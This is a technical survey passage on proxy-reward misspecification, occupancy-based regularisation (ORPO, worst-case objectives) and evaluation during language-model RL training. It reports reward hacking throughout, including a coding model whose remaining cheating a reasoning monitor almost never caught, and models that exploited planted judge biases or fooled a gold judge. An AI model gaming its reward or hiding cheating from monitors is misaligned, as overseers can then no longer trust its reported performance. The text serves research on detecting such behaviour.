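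In the two-state example, the uniform policy can serve as the reference. The correlation is 0.6, so the penalty λ is 0.8σ̂. The best policy under this objective always takes a in X and takes a in Y with probability 0.466. On the scale used elsewhere in the example, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.108 and the true return is 0.166.

### Why penalise visits instead of action probabilities

Penalising changes in the action probabilities is simpler. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy in each state, averaged over the states the agent visits. The entropy bonus is the special case with a uniform reference. In the two-state example, this penalty equals the penalty on changes in visits, because the agent's choices don't affect which states it visits.

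In the lobby example, suppose the reference policy enters room M in 1% of episodes and a new policy always enters it. The action probabilities differ only in the lobby, where the KL divergence is 4.6. The lobby accounts for 1% of discounted visits, so the average penalty on actions is 0.046. But the new policy visits each of its state-action pairs, in the lobby and afterwards, a hundred times as often as the reference policy does, so the penalty on visits, which is the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures, is 4.6. To offset the penalty on actions, a faulty proxy needs to overvalue M by only a hundredth as much per step as it would to offset the penalty on visits.

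Small changes can also add up, even when no single action is decisive. In the diabetes simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy reward includes the cost of insulin, so one trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to provide a general lower bound on the improvement in true return.

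They prefer chi-squared to KL because it responds more strongly to rare situations. The KL penalty on a visit grows with the logarithm of how much more common the pair has become, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. For a pair a hundred times as common as before, these are 4.6 and 99. (The objective uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which reduces the contrast.)

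### Experiments with the penalties

To estimate the divergence in large environments, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's visits from those of the reference policy. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two visit frequencies. They subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward, update the policy with the standard algorithm PPO, and alternate between training the two networks. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

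They tested it in the five environments where training on the proxy alone had led to reward hacking. They tried a range of strengths for each type of penalty, with five training runs at each strength. For chi-squared penalties, the strengths ranged from σ̂ down to 0.01σ̂, or down to 0.0001σ̂ for the language model. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength.

| Environment | Reference policy | Actions, KL | Actions, chi-squared | Visits, KL | Visits, chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
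|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Any of these penalties prevents the collapse seen without one. Penalising visits did better than penalising actions in all four environments where the two differ. The difference was clearest in glucose control, where the penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy, but the chi-squared penalty on visits achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, the same penalty achieved only 11%, because a policy that must stay close to a poor reference can't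 improve much.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalising visits to states regardless of the action taken, which their theory allows when the reward doesn't depend on the action. The results were less consistent. This penalty gave the best result in the pandemic simulation (−10.24, with KL), but in traffic the chi-squared version reached only −2.18, barely above the reference policy.

The evidence for using chi-squared instead of KL is weaker than the evidence for penalising visits. For the language model, the two differ by 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. In the tomato environment, the penalised policy scored higher than the policy trained on the true reward, so training there did not always find the optimum.

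Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength using the true reward. This is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the method, because a real user would not have the true reward. The theory gives a strength only if the user knows r. A rough estimate of r may be enough, though, because they also plotted the results over the whole range of strengths and found that chi-squared penalties and penalties on visits did well over a wider range than penalties on actions.

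### Optimising against every correlated reward

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is not the tightest that the correlation allows. Liu and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst-case return over all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Write g for the proxy gain divided by σ̂. The worst-case true gain, in units of σ, is then

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

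This objective has the same form as the one in Karwowski and colleagues. The correlation r corresponds to their cos θ, g is the movement along the proxy, and the last square root is the sideways movement. Here, though, distances and angles depend on how often the reference policy visits each situation, so errors in situations it visits often count heavily. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 is at an angle of 53 degrees to the true reward.

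Both correlation bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so either one shows when an improvement is certain, but they guarantee improvements of different sizes. In the two-state example, the method of Liu and colleagues gives a policy that takes action a in state Y with probability 0.475. This policy has a guaranteed true return of at least 0.1875, and it achieves exactly that because the true reward is one of the worst cases.

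Liu and colleagues derive the worst-case reward for any given policy in closed form, then alternate between computing it and improving the policy. They also offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This shrinks the set of possible rewards and expresses the worst case as a list of feature weights, so people can see which mistakes in the proxy would do the most damage.

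In experiments on five reward-hacking environments, they report higher worst-case returns than ORPO for both versions. We would expect this, since the method maximises worst-case return and ORPO maximises a looser bound. The more informative result is that the average return was also higher, and varied less, over a large range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward. They also find that robustness depends heavily on accurate estimates of the visits.

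Overestimating the correlation is dangerous with either method. If we assumed 0.9 instead of 0.6 in the example, both methods would choose the proxy's optimum, which has a true return of −1.0. Above a threshold of 0.894, every reward consistent with the assumed correlation favours b in Y. Underestimating is much safer. The method of Liu and colleagues chooses the same policy for any assumed correlation between 0 and that threshold.

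### Choosing by what is known

The table compares the methods in the two-state example, using the correct angle or correlation and the temperature that happens to give the highest true return. The worst-case objective measures returns relative to the uniform policy's return.

| Objective | Probability of a in Y | True return | Return if the proxy is right | Distance moved if the rewards swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
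| Proxy alone | 0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 70.7 |
| Entropy bonus, temperature 0.38 | 0.467 | 0.134 | 0.299 | 4.6 |
| Worst case within 5.7° | 0.49975 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.035 |
| Chi-squared penalty, r = 0.6 | 0.466 | 0.166 | 0.334 | 4.8 |
| Worst case at r = 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 | 3.5 |

All four alternatives choose a in X and act almost at random in Y. None of them can identify the better action in Y, because the proxy doesn't contain that information.

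An angle bound is the right basis when people can limit the error in every part of the reward table, for example because the environment is small or the reward comes from a known formula with uncertain coefficients. The worst-case objective then works even without a good policy to start from.

A trusted reference policy is usually easier to obtain. People can run it, evaluate a sample of its visits with the true reward, and estimate r from the results. They don't need to know anything about states the policy never visits, because the penalty keeps the agent out of them. But the penalty also keeps the agent from discovering much better behaviour that is very rare under the reference policy. If finding such behaviour is the reason for using reinforcement learning, the penalty may remove most of the benefit.

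An entropy bonus can still make results more repeatable when there is neither an angle bound nor a reference policy. If people refit the reward on slightly different data, a high enough temperature keeps the new policy close to the old one. But a stable policy can be consistently bad, and the bonus doesn't reveal whether it is. Without a bound or a reference policy, evaluating the actions on which plausible rewards disagree is likely to help more than any change to the objective. In the example, one reliable comparison of a and b in Y raises true return by 2.5.

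## Applying the analysis to language models

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning on proxy rewards, such as learned reward models, automatic checkers and other models acting as judges. The geometry still describes which policy is optimal for such a reward, but we can no longer compute the corners, angles and distances. In practice, people sample responses and judge a training run by an evaluation separate from the reward.

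### Text generation as a decision process

Xu models text generation as a decision process in which a state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far. An action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the state. Every response ends after a limited number of tokens, so we can set γ to 1. Each entry of the occupancy measure is then the probability that the model writes a particular prefix and continues it with a particular token.

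The model can never return to an earlier prefix, so it can't repeat a mistake in the same state the way the agent in Y does. But one early token changes every later state. Suppose two responses to the same prompt are 500 tokens long and first differ at the tenth token. The absolute differences between their visit counts sum to 982 out of a possible 1,000. This is true even if the responses match from the eleventh token onwards, because every later prefix contains the tenth token.

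Developers usually reward the complete response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 paper on imperfect rewards, defines the objective as the expected proxy reward over prompts from a data set and responses sampled from the model. This objective is linear in the response probabilities. For a single prompt, the polytope is therefore a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, with one corner for each complete response. Every two corners of a simplex share an edge, so a small change in the reward can replace the best response with any other that nearly ties with it, even if the two texts are very different.

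With a reward for complete responses, errors don't add up over tokens. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward for every response, moving to a policy with a higher proxy return can lower the true return by at most 2ε. A large loss therefore requires a large error on some responses, which an average over test data can hide. (If the reward pays for each token or step, small errors can add up again.)

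### What we can no longer compute

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. The linear programme for a language model has an unknown for every combination of prefix and next token, which is too many to write down. The programme for the 10 × 10 grid had only 500 unknowns, so we could solve it even though we couldn't list the corners.

We have to estimate occupancy measures from samples. Two batches of 1,000 long responses from the same model may have no response in common and share few prefixes beyond the first few tokens. If we compared their visit counts directly, the occupancy measure would seem to have moved far through the polytope, even though the policy hadn't changed. This noise would probably make the angle-based stopping rule end the run almost immediately.

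Some quantities are still easy to compute. We can estimate the proxy return by averaging the proxy reward over sampled responses. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so we can calculate the exact ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to it. To estimate a KL penalty, we only need to average the logarithm of this ratio over samples.

A neural network also can't represent every policy, and those it can represent need not form a convex set. Suppose a network in the two-state example had one parameter, w, and took action a with probability σ(w) in X and σ(3w) in Y, where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0, both probabilities are 0.5. At w = 2, they are 0.88 and 0.998. The point halfway between these two policies has probabilities of 0.69 and 0.75. The network can't represent this point, even though it lies in the polytope, because a network that takes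 a in X with probability 0.69 must take a in Y with probability 0.92.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return rises more and more slowly, but their proof relies on a straight line between two points of the run, which may not be available for a network. A run can also get stuck at a policy that no small change to the network improves, even though better policies exist. A plateau in proxy return therefore doesn't show that training has reached the proxy's optimum.

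### Evidence for abrupt changes of policy

Xu's discontinuity proof requires tied optimal actions, which Xu argues are common in language. Several wordings may be equally good, and a reward based only on the final answer gives every correct response the same score. Such a reward lies on a switching boundary where a huge number of corners tie, and any small extra term determines which of them is optimal. Learned rewards can easily contain such terms. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that reward models frequently give contradictory preferences when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning.

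To test how sensitive policies are in practice, Xu trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. Two versions differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. A third used the original reward models, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes caused what Xu describes as large shifts on safety and human-value benchmarks outside the training data.

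This is the most direct evidence in the paper because the changes were deliberate and isolated. But Xu does not say how much the reward model was changed, and describes only one trained model per setting. Without repeated runs, we can't tell how much two models trained with the same rewards and data would differ because of their random seeds.

The training settings also complicate the comparison with the theorem. The runs included a KL penalty, so the optimum should have moved continuously with the reward, but the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001. With that coefficient and unscaled rewards, raising one response's reward by 0.01 relative to another multiplies the ratio of their optimal probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000. The runs also normalised rewards within each group of eight responses to a prompt. This usually involves dividing by the spread of the group's rewards, so a tiny difference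 between near-tied responses can produce as large an update as a big one.

Xu also reinterprets results that other researchers had already published.

| Setting | Reward or change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | Added penalty when a monitor detects cheating in the model's written reasoning | More honest solutions, but the monitor almost never caught the remaining cheating |
| Mathematical reasoning (Qwen2.5-7B) | Correct final answers only | Correct answers rose from 13.6% to 28.4%; responses obeying all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5% |
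| Control of response length | Added penalty of 0.0003 per token of deviation from the requested length | The model learned to match the length without losing accuracy |
| Human feedback | Reward model fitted to human preferences | Human ratings rose by 9.4 points; actual correctness fell by 1.8 |
| Mixed training data | Removed a data set or changed the proportions | Large, uneven changes in benchmark scores |

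These cases show that models neglect what the reward leaves out and that adding terms to the reward can change their behavior. They don't show that a small change in the reward caused a jump in the policy. Xu acknowledges that it is unknown how much the monitoring penalty changes the reward, and that changing the data mixture is a significant intervention. Even the length penalty is not always small, since a deviation of 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3 from the reward and a correct answer earns 1. Xu also states that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

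*Rate or Fate?* (2026) provides a cleaner test by varying the error rates of an automatic checker. If the checker accepts a share TPR of correct responses and a share FPR of incorrect ones, the expected reward gap between the two is J = TPR − FPR. The switching boundary is at J = 0, as it was at a gap of zero in Y. When J is positive, training drives out incorrect responses and noise mainly slows it down, but when J is negative, incorrect responses take over. A checker that accepts 70% of correct and 60% of incorrect responses therefore still trains the model toward correct responses, while swapping the two rates would train it toward incorrect ones.

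This setting has a single kind of controlled noise, while real checkers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of response, so the gap may be positive on average but negative for some tasks.

### Telling a switch from an unstable run

Two training runs can end at different policies even when the optimal policy is the same for both. Xu notes that random batches and noisy gradient estimates keep disturbing the policy, and that this noise can more easily push it from one strategy to another when the two earn nearly the same reward.

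Repeating each run with several seeds is the minimum requirement. If the optimum has switched, policies trained on different rewards should differ more than policies trained on the same reward. Training on a series of mixtures of the two rewards would also help. If there is a switch, policies should change sharply at some mixing proportion, the same one for every seed, and be similar to each other within each side of it. If the training process is unstable, results would vary between seeds at every proportion.

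We can also score each final policy under both rewards, including any KL penalty. If both runs found their optima, each policy scores at least as high as the other under its own training reward. If the second run's policy scores higher than the first run's policy under the first reward, the first run missed its optimum, and the difference between the policies is at least partly due to training. This test requires no further training, but it does need enough samples to measure small differences in return.

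Results on benchmarks from outside the training data are poor evidence of a switch. Prompts that never occur in training are like states that no policy visits, because behaviour on them doesn't affect the training return. Two models could behave almost identically on the training prompts and differ widely on a safety benchmark because they generalise differently. Xu's experiments therefore need the same comparison on prompts from the training distribution.

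### Stopping when an evaluation falls

Developers who have no usable bound on the angle between the rewards can periodically measure performance with an evaluation that the reward doesn't depend on. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for platforms that train many models on shared hardware. The rule stops a run after the evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint, or saved copy of the model.

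In the main test, 98.3% of the runs the rule stopped were overoptimising the reward. The rule stopped 99.3% of all overoptimising runs and 1.5% of healthy ones. A rule based only on a plateau in the training loss stopped 38.3% of the overoptimising runs, and one that stopped every run at 65% of its planned length also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones.

However, Zhang and colleagues simulated all the runs, generating 200 jobs for each of five random seeds with score curves drawn from formulas. In 60% of the jobs that used human-feedback training, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept improving apart from noise. The rule therefore had to distinguish only between these two shapes. They say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs.

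When the noise in the evaluation had a standard deviation of 0.05, 91.3% of the stopped runs were overoptimising, and the rule wrongly stopped 7.2% of healthy runs. At 0.12, 81.1% of the stopped runs were overoptimising, and the rule wrongly stopped 14.0% of healthy runs and missed 30% of the overoptimising ones.

A real run might also level off, which the simulated healthy runs did not. If the true score is constant and the noise is independent between evaluations, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. Over 20 evaluations, the chance that this happens at least once is about 97%. Stopping then does no harm if the plateau is permanent, but it ends the run too early if the score would have risen again.

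A fall in true reward can also be temporary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes several possible paths for true reward, including an immediate decline and a decline followed by an improvement. In the two-state example, steepest ascent on the proxy that swaps the entries for X makes true return fall and then improve. If evaluations were frequent enough to detect the initial fall, the rule would keep the uniform policy, which has a true return of 0, although the full run ends at 1.0.

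When compute is cheap, developers can let the run finish and choose a checkpoint afterwards. This protects against a Goodhart drop just as well as stopping early, and it can't miss a later recovery. In the simulations, stopping early saved only 9.9% of the planned compute with evaluations every 15% of a run, and 24.1% with evaluations every 5%.

Choosing the best checkpoint makes its score look better than it is. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will overstate the true one by about 2.8 points on average. The final score should therefore come from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

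### How far performance falls in real runs

Several 2026 papers measured real runs in which performance fell while the proxy kept rising. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained an agent on a reward for its behaviour and tracked how often its answers exactly matched the correct ones on held-out questions. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used one judge to score responses against a list of criteria and a separate "gold" judge to score responses to prompts from other benchmarks. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write longer legal answers with more citations and jargon, then tested it on yes-or-no legal questions.

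| Run | Independent measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why* | Exact match | 26.8% (step 500) | 19.9% (step 1,000) |
| *Rubric Dropout*, medicine | Gold judge | 31.2% (peak, near step 240) | 28.2% (mean of steps 400–600) |
| *Rubric Dropout*, science | Gold judge | 67.5% (peak) | 50.4% (mean of steps 400–600) |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Accuracy | 50.0% (before training) | 7.2% (after training) |

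The science run in *Rubric Dropout* is probably the strongest of these results, because the score peaked and then fell by 22 points within 600 steps. In the medical run, the gold score fell only slightly, but the proxy was still misleading because it rose to 72% during the decline.

Sahoo and Shenk found the largest fall, but it is weak evidence about the model's legal ability. The model was already at chance before training. After training, its responses filled the 256-token limit and usually lacked the required answer line, so the share with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of space. Testing it with a higher limit would help distinguish the two.

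*What Broke & Why* doubled the maximum length, and performance collapsed again. The paper takes this as proof that the structure of the reward was at fault. The result is evidence against the length limit as the root cause, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as unstable updates.

A better proxy can prevent the divergence, at least by some measures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges with a reference panel of other models. Before training, 76–82% of the weaker judge's verdicts matched the panel's, compared with 92% of the stronger judge's. In training with the weaker judge, the proxy score rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. With the stronger judge, the two scores stayed close.

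Each of these measurements compares a proxy with a different measure of success during one run. They are evidence of Goodhart drops and divergence, but none shows that a small change in the reward caused a jump between optimal policies.

### What an independent evaluation can miss

An evaluation can detect a drop in average performance on the kinds of prompts it contains if the drop is large compared with the noise. An accuracy of 30% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a drop of one point between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance. A test of 1,000 prompts will also probably miss a disastrous response that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

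Averages can also hide more common failures. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models that learn to program from imperfect automatic tests. In one run, overall performance on held-out tests stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. Yet close to half of the reward that the training tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in tasks the researchers could identify beforehand. Separate results for each group of tasks would have revealed the problem.

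The evaluation may miss the same flaws as the proxy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, describes a training experiment in which a strong judge did not become more likely to credit responses wrongly. But when other judges compared responses without the list of criteria, they preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the criteria accurately, but the criteria were incomplete. In another experiment it describes, the trained model's responses also fooled the gold judge. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence if both judges reward the same superficial features.

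Researchers can test their detection methods by planting errors in the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which the judge has known biases. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that examined the runs without seeing the judge flagged all six hacked runs. Reading late-training samples can thus reveal problems that the score doesn't show, although a planted bias may be easier to recognise than a natural one.

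Even a perfect evaluation measures only the policies that training produces. A score that never falls doesn't show whether a much better policy is out of reach or how close the reward is to a switching boundary. To find out whether a small error in the reward would have changed the result, developers have to train again with plausible alternative rewards and several seeds, then compare the final policies on the same independent evaluation.
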